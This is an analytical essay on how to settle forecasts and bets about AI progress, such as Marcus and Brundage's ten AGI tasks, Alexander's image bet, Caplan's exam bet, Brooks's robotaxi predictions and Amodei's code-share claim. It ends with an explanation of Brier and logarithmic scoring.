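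The terms also limit how far developers can adapt a system to a task. Ten completely separate systems would not count, and neither would a system built from scratch for a single task. Some preparation is acceptable, because people also watch films and read screenplays before they write a good screenplay. A reader suggested that a specialised program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize, might meet the science task. The judges could reject it as too narrow, since they may also decide how general a successful system is.

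Readers of Marcus and Brundage's post quickly found questions that would divide a panel. One had spent part of the holidays arguing about how far the makers of *The Sound of Music* wanted viewers to see Baroness Schraeder as a Nazi sympathiser. Some of those arguing had seen the film more than five times and still could not answer. The same reader mentioned the debate over whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Marcus replied that a great answer to such a question would be "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side. Another reader insisted that the film settles the question, because the killer checks the soles of his boots as he leaves the house, and that an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI. If two judges disagreed in this way, one would pass an answer that the other failed.

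Repeatability is a more serious gap. A reader pointed out that an AI might produce one legal brief without invented cases by luck, and that its supporters could cite that brief and ignore the failures. Marcus and Brundage used the word "reliably" for only two tasks, the novels and the code, and gave no success rate for either. The coding task's 10,000 lines could also be easy or very hard to write. A reader noted that an operating system's core is much harder to write than a blogging site, and that some programming languages express far more logic per line than others.

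Another reader proposed that judges of the books and screenplays read unfamiliar works without knowing who wrote them. The AI would pass if the judges placed its work among the prizewinners. This would protect the AI from judges who dislike machine writing, but the result would still depend on the judges' taste and on which human works they read alongside the AI's.

Marcus and Brundage made the proofs task more precise after publication. Litt, the mathematician who later conceded his own bet, had raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who originally framed the task. Under the amendment, the judges test the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it must convert all 20. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or that the AI can build up to by reading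 a limited number of extra pages. The bettors left that number to be announced.

The amendment makes the papers easier but sets a strict pass mark of 20 conversions in a row. An AI that succeeds on 95% of such papers has a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20), and one that succeeds on 99% has an 82% chance. A published proof can also contain a mistake that makes a faithful conversion impossible. The judges have the final say, so they could replace such a paper but don't have to.

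### The ten tasks in late 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. A forum thread by gleem, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus's first reactions, which he described as very tentative. He called the model impressive and hoped to see whether it could make progress on the ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them.

When no AI has succeeded at a task, the reason may be that one tried and failed, or that nobody held a trial that met the bet's terms. For most of the ten tasks, the lack of a trial seems the better explanation.

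The video game task has some of the closest evidence, from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out what to do. Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one designed for OpenAI's models. The second scaffold compresses long histories and keeps the model's earlier reasoning available for it to build on. Because Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring, the higher score is probably more relevant.

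Cost is not an obstacle either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. People were much cheaper, at about $13 for each game they attempted, but the bet does not require AI to match that. The judges would still have to decide whether success on these games shows that an AI can learn "almost any" video game, including large commercial ones.

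Evidence on long programs is strong but concerns a slightly different task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), AI often completes very large jobs when its work is easy to check. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly. Marcus and Brundage ask for code without bugs, which human programmers rarely achieve at that length, and they allow the instructions to come from a non-expert, who may not be able to specify tests. A judge could fail every program by reading "bug-free" literally, or might already count the task as done by reading it as "no serious faults".

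Redwood Research also expects that fairly simple improvements to scaffolds will make AI considerably more useful for such work than the tools most people have. The judges are supposed to ask what ten person-weeks of work could achieve, so a panel that looked only at products on sale would underestimate AI.

AI systems can now write long proofs in languages that a computer checks step by step, including proofs of theorems that no person had proved before. Finding and formalising a new proof seems harder than formalising an existing one, so AI can probably do much of what the proofs task requires. But the amendment allows no failures in 20 papers, and developers often publish their successes without saying how many attempts failed. No one has yet selected the papers and run the test.

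The science task is more open to argument. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. Astra solved 49 of them without human hints, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The problems were at research level, but someone had already chosen them and knew the answers, whereas a paradigm-shifting discovery usually also requires finding the right question.

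AI has also made discoveries in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. The judges would have to decide whether a famous theorem counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and how much guidance a mathematician can give before it exceeds "little or no human involvement".

Nobody seems to have run a suitable trial for the films, novels, obituaries or legal briefs, although all four would be fairly cheap to test. For example, a panel could buy ten novels on the day they come out and write its own questions. "Not achieved" fits books and screenplays best, since no AI work seems to have won recognition at the level of a Pulitzer or an Oscar, but a blind comparison might change even that verdict.

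If the judges passed the seven tasks that do not mention a prize, Brundage would need only one of the other three. The science task looks like his best chance but is also one of the hardest to judge.

### Alexander's bet on image generators

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten made a much smaller bet with more precise terms, and people still argued about who had won. In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought fixing this would require AI to really understand the world. Alexander bet him $100 that the best image generator would get such combinations right by 1 June 2025.

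They agreed on five prompts:

- A library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth.
- A factory scene in oils, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat.
- Digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
- A 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.
- Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

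The AI would draw ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the ten was correct "in every particular", and Alexander needed three successes. If he and Vitor disagreed, the essayist Gwern would decide.

Judging each prompt by the best of ten pictures made the bet much easier to win than it sounds. If an AI gets each picture right only 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With five prompts, it would succeed on three or more about 99% of the time. Vitor realised soon after making the bet that the terms were too generous, but did not try to withdraw.

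Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded someone at Google to run the prompts through its Imagen model, with robots in place of people because Imagen did not generate people. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. He admitted that the robot with the basketball was only "sort of" a farmer, but made allowances because the original bet had not required a robot.

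Many readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to rate the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama, because some saw a globe on its rump instead of a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. The company also showed workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a bell on the llama's tail, or a farmer or cathedral in the basketball picture.

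In another test, 20 workers compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's without knowing which was which. They preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts, although Alexander had scored it zero. Surge AI concluded that only the cat picture clearly qualified and that the bet should continue. Alexander accepted this, even though he and Vitor had named Gwern as the judge.

The forecast then also depended on who judged the bet. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, by the end of 2023. Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but the answer was no. Chen's team tested two newer generators, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, in January 2024. DALL-E 3 did better, passing the cat and farmer prompts, one fewer than the bet required.

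In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025, so he and the forecasters agreed that the models would improve. The forecasters may have overestimated how fast that would happen, or underestimated how strictly Chen would read the prompts. Some traders who had bet on the same question were furious with Chen.

By December 2024, the post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* had credited Google's newer model with four of the five prompts, using only four pictures for each. Alexander later credited it with three, because he could not see lipstick on the fox. Either score would have won the bet, but he could not reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet continue.

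The result was much clearer at the deadline. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that on 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's GPT-4o model got all five prompts right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he still had to explain why he would call the basketball red when the whole picture had a yellow tint. Looking back, Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which seemed to have got some pictures right by accident. If the bet had been settled in his favour in 2022, it would have dated the solution almost three years too early.

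Marcus still disputed what the result meant after the judges had settled who won. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he agreed that Alexander had met the terms but denied that AI had mastered the skill of combining parts into a whole. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five unusual characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that the model failed on a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper.

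Having a judge write the prompts and keep them secret until the deadline would have removed the worry that models might be trained on them, but Alexander and Vitor would have had to trust the judge to write fair prompts.

### Caplan's economics exams

Caplan made his bet after ChatGPT got a D on a midterm from his labour economics course. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when Barnett challenged him, as Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett chooses an AI, and Caplan gives it his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett paid his own $500 up front in January 2023.

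Caplan writes and grades the exams, so he could favour himself. To limit this, the terms require him to use the same grading scale for the AI as for his students. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. If they have to exclude more than four exams, Barnett gets his money back. The AI can take each exam only once, so Barnett, unlike Alexander, cannot count the best of several attempts.

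The first result came within three months. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. An A required 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years. He refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning through luck, and because inflation was reducing the value of what he might have to repay. An AI that gets an A on about nine exams in ten would fall short of five As in six exams about 11% of the time, which is consistent with his estimate.

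Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the earlier exam had entered GPT-4's training data, though friends assured him it had not. To check, he gave the model an exam from a new course. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. An A required only 50. Caplan called the result "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

Readers then complained about the grading. One question was whether people who want their donations to do the most good should fund a universal basic income or an experiment to test one. GPT-4 answered that an experiment could provide useful evidence. Caplan took off five of the 15 points, partly because the answer missed what he considered the real purpose of such an experiment, to convince supporters that the policy was a mistake. One reader said Caplan was taking off points because GPT-4 disagreed with his politics.

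The complaint seems fair, but it makes the result more convincing. Any such bias lowered GPT-4's mark, and the model still finished 24 points above the boundary for an A. Caplan also stood to lose money and a perfect betting record, so his A is better evidence than an A from Barnett would have been. If Caplan had ruled against the AI on a close call, Barnett would have needed the appeal to Tabarrok.

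## When a product arrives in a different form from the one forecast

Even a fair and well-informed judge may struggle to grade a forecast when the product that arrives differs from the one the forecaster had in mind and matches only part of the forecast's wording. The forecaster and critics can then each cite the part that supports their side.

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that US residents would not be able to buy a flying car before 2036. He meant a vehicle that can both drive and fly. Since then, as Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, people have started using the name for electric helicopters that have no wheels and can't move on the ground. Readers of calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, on the technology forum Hacker News, argued over whether the start-up Alef was about to prove Brooks wrong. Alef had begun making a vehicle closer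 to what Brooks meant, but it would be limited to about 25 miles an hour on public roads. If Alef sells it to the public, the prediction will fail on its literal wording, although few people would say that flying cars had arrived.

Graders can also test something the forecaster did not mention. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than radiologists.

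### Brooks's forecasts of driverless taxis

Brooks worded most of his 2018 predictions about driverless taxis as "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year. It holds even if the technology is late or never arrives, so it is safer than predicting a particular year.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in as many as 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. He noted beside the second prediction that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this.

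Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has tested both predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) considered the 50-city prediction safe. Waymo was operating in five cities and had promised five more in 2026. Even if it kept that promise, it would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

The other prediction was harder to grade. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo now ran a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not accept that he had been wrong, because people were still helping the cars remotely. A year later he left that judgement unchanged.

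Until January 2025, Brooks marked each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He then added a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", for something that looks just like what he had said would take much longer but isn't what companies had promised. He uses it mostly for products that seem to work without human intervention but rely on people the companies don't disclose.

### The people who help the cars

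Brooks counts three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at images from a car's cameras and instruct it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers find stranded cars through an app called Honk and fix small problems. They can earn about $20 for closing a door that a passenger left open.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars depend on the remote staff. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from the staff. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. It said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

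Brooks has an economic reason for caring about remote help. A taxi without a driver should be much cheaper to run, but paying people to help the car uses up some of the saving. He says companies don't publish how often their cars need help, though people believe they need it every few miles.

By a rough calculation, even frequent help might be affordable. Suppose a taxi averages 15 miles an hour and asks for help every five miles, and each request takes a person 30 seconds. The taxi then needs help for 30 seconds in every 20 minutes, or 2.5% of the time. One person could look after up to 40 such cars if their requests never overlapped, which would save most of the cost of 40 drivers. Requests do overlap in a power cut, so a company has to employ more than one person per 40 cars or accept that its cars will sometimes block the streets.

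### The charge of rule-lawyering

On Hacker News, a reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering", noting that California requires companies to report disengagements and that Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Someone who had apparently worked on such systems replied that the companies were the ones doing the lawyering. A disengagement means the car returns fully to manual control, so remote help doesn't count, and companies closely guard their figures for remote help.

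bhelkey partly accepted this. Cruise, a rival service that General Motors has since closed, had needed human help about every five miles, and bhelkey agreed that a car like that was not really driving itself. The same would be true of Waymo if its cars needed help every 10 to 20 minutes. Another reader pointed out that Waymo's remote staff don't steer or brake, but give instructions such as "pull over here". By the end, the two sides mostly disagreed about a number that neither had.

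Brooks says that in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean a car that needed no further human control once it had a destination. He may be right, but in his prediction he wrote only "driverless", and most people would use that word for a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

Brooks has a better defence in the word "arbitrary", which was in the original prediction. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025, and reports that the app chose where to pick him up and that the car rarely stopped right at his house. A human driver would usually have done so. This objection doesn't depend on anything the company keeps secret, and he could have relied on it without adding a condition about remote staff.

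bhelkey found a clearer example of an added condition in another of Brooks's predictions. He had written that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. When grading it, he excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they arrive. Neither condition was in the original. A reader defended him on the ground that these robots don't go around clutter but charge through it. bhelkey replied that this would have been a fair reason, but Brooks had not given it.

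### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction to count services with remote operators, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He still considered the prediction safe, because he expected Waymo to finish the year with ten cities and did not see how it could reach 50 in 2027.

Waymo passed ten cities soon afterwards. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had therefore added nine cities in eight months. To reach 50 before 2028, it would have to add 36 more in 16 months, about twice that rate. Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

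The total depends on how people count. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) lists 13 metropolitan areas on the same date. Waymo's Bay Area service also runs from San Francisco to San Jose, itself one of the country's largest cities. Opening dates are ambiguous too. In September Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) did not announce until 14 October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car. That difference could have decided a bet with a deadline of 30 September.

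Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so a forecast in miles would have overstated how much people travel in them. The company was still expanding in October, when it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

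The next table shows how three of Brooks's predictions stand under the two definitions.

| Prediction | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Right | Right, since Waymo had only three cities at the start of 2025 |
| 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Right so far | Right so far, and probably safe |
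| Arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in one major US city, no earlier than 2032 | Right so far | Wrong by about eight years, unless Waymo's choice of stopping places disqualifies it |

The definition changes the result only for the last prediction. Brooks relaxed it for the 50-city prediction, where it made no difference, but in his summer update he still cited Waymo's remote helpers as a reason to claim that his predictions with later dates were accurate. This is the strongest evidence for the charge of rule-lawyering. However, he published his reasoning and kept the original wording visible, so readers can regrade the predictions themselves.

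In the ten-city prediction, Brooks also expected that people would drive the cars themselves when the cars weren't working as taxis. Tesla had promised its customers this arrangement, saying they would earn money from their cars while they weren't using them. Waymo instead runs a fleet used only as taxis, so on a strict reading no city has the service Brooks described.

Tesla's own taxis are a harder case. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Its taxis in Austin then carried an employee in the front passenger seat, and he thought its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that these employees seemed to be gone. On 3 September Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals,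 onto the streets of Austin.

Tesla has put driverless cars on the road sooner than Brooks expected, but whether this proves him wrong depends on what he meant by "real" and "realistic". Tesla has just over 200 cars without safety drivers in six cities, compared with more than 4,000 for Waymo (Condon, 2026, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*). In October it enlarged its service area in Houston but had only 34 cars to cover it, so customers there might wait a long time for a ride (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). The Cybercab may also run into trouble with regulators, according to Roy (2026, *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*).

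### What the executives promised

Brooks also tracks 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen had deadlines of 2025 or earlier, and by his count, none of those had come true by 1 January 2026.

The first half of that claim is damning. The second half depends partly on Brooks's definition, since an executive who had promised driverless taxis in one city could now cite Waymo. If remote help is allowed, a forecast of such a service for 2020 was about four years too early, while Brooks's forecast was about eight years too late. But many of the executives had promised something more ambitious. People originally expected to own a self-driving car, and Brooks notes that the term now mostly refers to taxis.

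In October 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which would have meant about 60. He also wanted to open the service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Brooks found it operating in none of them. These forecasts gave numbers, cities and a date, so nobody had to argue about what "driverless" meant.

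### Altman's agents

The argument about AI agents began when Altman (2025) wrote in January that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies".

A company could already buy an AI agent when he wrote this. Cognition had put its programming agent, Devin, on general sale in December 2024, and Anthropic had been letting developers try a model that operated a mouse and keyboard since October. OpenAI followed with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, later in January 2025. If buying an agent counts as it joining the workforce, the first agents had joined before 2025 began. Whether the forecast was right therefore depends mostly on how much agents had to change a company's output.

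OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, soon made a more concrete forecast. He said that ChatGPT would go from being clever to doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport uses these examples to show that OpenAI meant agents for general office work, not just programming. Weil's forecast was easier to check than Altman's and proved less accurate.

Altman's descriptions of agents changed during the year. In February he wrote that OpenAI was starting to release agents that would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He asked readers to imagine a programming agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, though it would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. In June he wrote that 2025 had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive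 work". Doing cognitive work is a much easier standard to meet than changing a company's output.

The February description fits the coding agents of late 2026 well, since they can often complete very large jobs when the work is easy to check. But agents have mostly arrived as tools that employees direct, and the general AI office worker that Weil described has been slower to appear.

One of Newport's readers suggested that programming came first because its problems have more structure than booking flights or negotiating over a house, and because the executives who buy coding agents hope to save on salaries. An agent that books hotels mainly helps consumers, who will pay less for it. Another reader had agreed with Newport until November 2025, when OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on a small home computer, arrived. This reader then thought it possible that agents would replace some workers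 within a few years, but OpenClaw came too late to change many companies' output in 2025.

### How graders ruled on the agents

Newport and Willison both made an exception for coding agents when they judged the year, but AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's forecast as missed. The site had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four of them, including Altman's, as misses.

Newport treats coding agents as older than the forecast, writing that Claude Code had become impressive in previous years. But Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, after Altman's post. Its rapid growth that year is therefore evidence for Altman's forecast, and probably the best he has. A software company whose programmers adopted it could reasonably say that an agent had changed its output.

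Traders in a small prediction market needed stricter rules. The question, *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change*, was based on the sentence in his blog post. It would count as a Yes if the main news networks reported mass layoffs of office workers due to AI, or if total factor productivity in American business grew by more than 5% for reasons other than a recession or recovery. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it, and it usually grows by around 1% a year. At one point the traders put the chance of a Yes at 10%.

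These rules are easy to apply, but they test a much bigger claim than Altman's. He wrote about the first agents and didn't say how many companies they would affect. If agents had doubled the output of a hundred software firms, national productivity would hardly have moved. Layoffs are also a poor measure of output, because a company can use agents to produce more with the same staff. A price of 10% therefore showed that traders doubted an economic upheaval in 2025, but it was weak evidence about whether agents would be useful to some companies.

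"May see" rules nothing out, so graders can only judge a looser reading of the sentence. On the most natural reading, Altman was right about programming but wrong about office work in general, and 2025 was too early for most companies. The forecast of burrito-ordering assistants in the scenario *AI 2027* has the same problem, because it also set no threshold for wide use.

### Whose code, and who wrote it

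In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast that seems much more precise. He expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months. The first part was due by September 2025 and the second by March 2026.

The forecast has a number and a date, but "the code" could mean all the code in the world, the code of professional programmers or the code at Anthropic. "Writing" could mean producing the text, or deciding what the program should do and checking that it does.

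If the forecast referred to the whole industry, it clearly failed. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, cites figures of about 25% for Google in late 2024 and roughly 30% for Microsoft in mid-2025. These companies probably used more AI than most, so the industry-wide share is unlikely to have approached 90% within a few months.

In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that AI now wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, though he then limited this to many of its teams. Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the share was "probably closer to 90% than 50%" on a very broad count, which would include scripts run once and thrown away. But it estimated that AI wrote only about half of the code that employees merged into shared projects.

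By January 2026 some engineers had gone further. Boris Cherny, who leads the work on Claude Code, said he had submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. An OpenAI researcher known as roon also said he no longer wrote any code, as Fortune (2026) reports. Such engineers are unusually keen users of their own companies' products, so they aren't representative of the average employee. For Cherny, writing software had come to mean planning and checking Claude's changes, and if he worked eight hours each day and did nothing else, he had about 20 minutes for each one.

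Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports a company-wide figure that Anthropic has since published in a securities filing. Anthropic therefore met the 90% threshold no later than 18 months after Amodei's forecast, which had allowed six months at most. The filing is better evidence than a remark on a stage because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

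Google DeepMind's figures from the same month show why this doesn't settle what "writing" means. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The two companies' figures are compatible, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still guide most changes.

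| Meaning of the forecast | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces 90% of all professional code | No | No reliable count |
| AI produces 90% of the code merged at Anthropic | No, about half | Yes, over 90% in September |
| AI produces 90% of everything that runs at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Perhaps | Very likely |
| AI completes 90% of code changes at Google DeepMind without human steering | No figure | No, about 12% |

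### Why a share of the code can mislead

A high AI share doesn't show that people have stopped writing code, because the total can grow. Anthropic also says in its filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the figure were exactly 45 times and AI wrote exactly 90% of the code, the remaining 10% would still be 4.5 times what an engineer contributed per day in 2024. But Anthropic says that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing line by line, so they probably write less code than before.

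AI also makes some code so easy to produce that people ask for much more of it, such as tests, charts and small tools they would not have bothered to write by hand. Each extra line raises the AI share without replacing any human work. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day but starts asking AI for 900 lines of tests a day, the AI share goes from zero to 90%.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines was not a relevant metric. AI Forecast Ledger also marks it as missed.

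Both verdicts are right for September 2025, but Taylor's reason is open to question. Lines are the most natural way to measure an amount of code, and Amodei gave no sign that he meant anything else. A grader can fairly criticize the forecast for measuring the wrong thing, but that doesn't make it false. This matters if the deadline is later, because a forecast that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026 came true on the ordinary reading. Someone who rejects line counts would need another reason to mark it wrong.

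Amodei made a more demanding forecast at Davos in January 2026, when he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. This forecast avoids the problem with line counts because it covers the whole job. The period runs until January 2027, and Google DeepMind's figure suggests that at least one leading company was still well short of that level in October.

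### Wording that would have settled each case

The forecasts could have named a measure, a source and a place. The versions below stay close to what each forecaster seems to have meant.

| Forecast | Possible wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Before 2032, anyone can hail a taxi with nobody in it at any hour across at least 40 square miles of one of the 20 largest US cities. On 90 of 100 test rides between random addresses, it stops within 100 yards of both. Remote staff may give instructions but may not steer. | Waymo appears to meet everything except perhaps the 100 yards, which bettors could check for the price of 100 rides |
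| Agents joining the workforce | In McKinsey's 2025 survey, at least 25% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling AI agents | Yes, 27% |
| Agents changing companies' output | In the same survey, at least half of respondents credit AI with some effect on operating earnings | No, a little over a third |
| AI-written code | In September 2025, AI produces at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic's staff merge into shared projects, by a method the company publishes | Probably no, but yes with the date moved to September 2026, if the filing counts lines |

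The agent forecast needs two rows because Altman's sentence contains two claims, the second about the effect of agents. The survey question for the second row covers all AI, so it is only a proxy for that effect. These thresholds are also easier to choose now that the results are known than they would have been in January 2025, when a forecaster would have had to guess.

Brooks could have ruled out remote help, but then he would have needed a limit, such as one request per 100 miles, and a company willing to publish the figure. Waymo doesn't have to publish it, just as Tesla didn't have to publish the error rate in the 2022 bet. The wording would also have needed a rule for missing data. Counting missing data as too much help would have let Brooks win without anyone knowing how well the cars drove, while counting it as no help would have let Waymo beat him by withholding the figure.

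Forecasters can also list possible near misses and decide in advance how each will count. For taxis, the list might have included a car with an employee in the passenger seat, a car followed by another car, and a car that requests guidance from a remote operator. All three have since appeared on American streets. For code, the list might have included AI drafts that a person rewrites, and tests that nobody would have written by hand. A forecaster won't think of every form a product could take, but listing some in advance leaves fewer to argue about after the deadline.

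## Scoring a forecaster's record

The simplest way to score a forecaster is to count the forecasts that came true. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, shows one hit in five settled forecasts. But the site aims to log the "loudest" public predictions about AI, which tend to be extreme. A site that logged cautious predictions about the same industry would show a much higher rate.

The difficulty of predictions also varies within a single record. The State of AI Report (2026) is a yearly review of AI that ends with about ten predictions for the next year. In 2024 its team correctly predicted that challengers would not significantly weaken Nvidia's market position. In 2025 they wrongly predicted that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch. Anyone could raise their hit rate by making only easy predictions like the one about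 Nvidia.

Counting hits ignores probabilities. Someone who called an event 55% likely and someone who called it 95% likely both get one hit if it happens. If it doesn't, both get one miss, although the second person was much further off.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score averages the squared gaps between n probabilities p and their outcomes o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

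Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80% to each of five events, four of which happen, averages (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives a worse 0.30. If the score were the unsquared gap, reporting 70% would give 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

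The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. An 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way.

The two scores differ most when something very unexpected happens. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to such a problem. Todd was still far less surprised than most of the field, since the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had been about 2054.

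| Probability given to the event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

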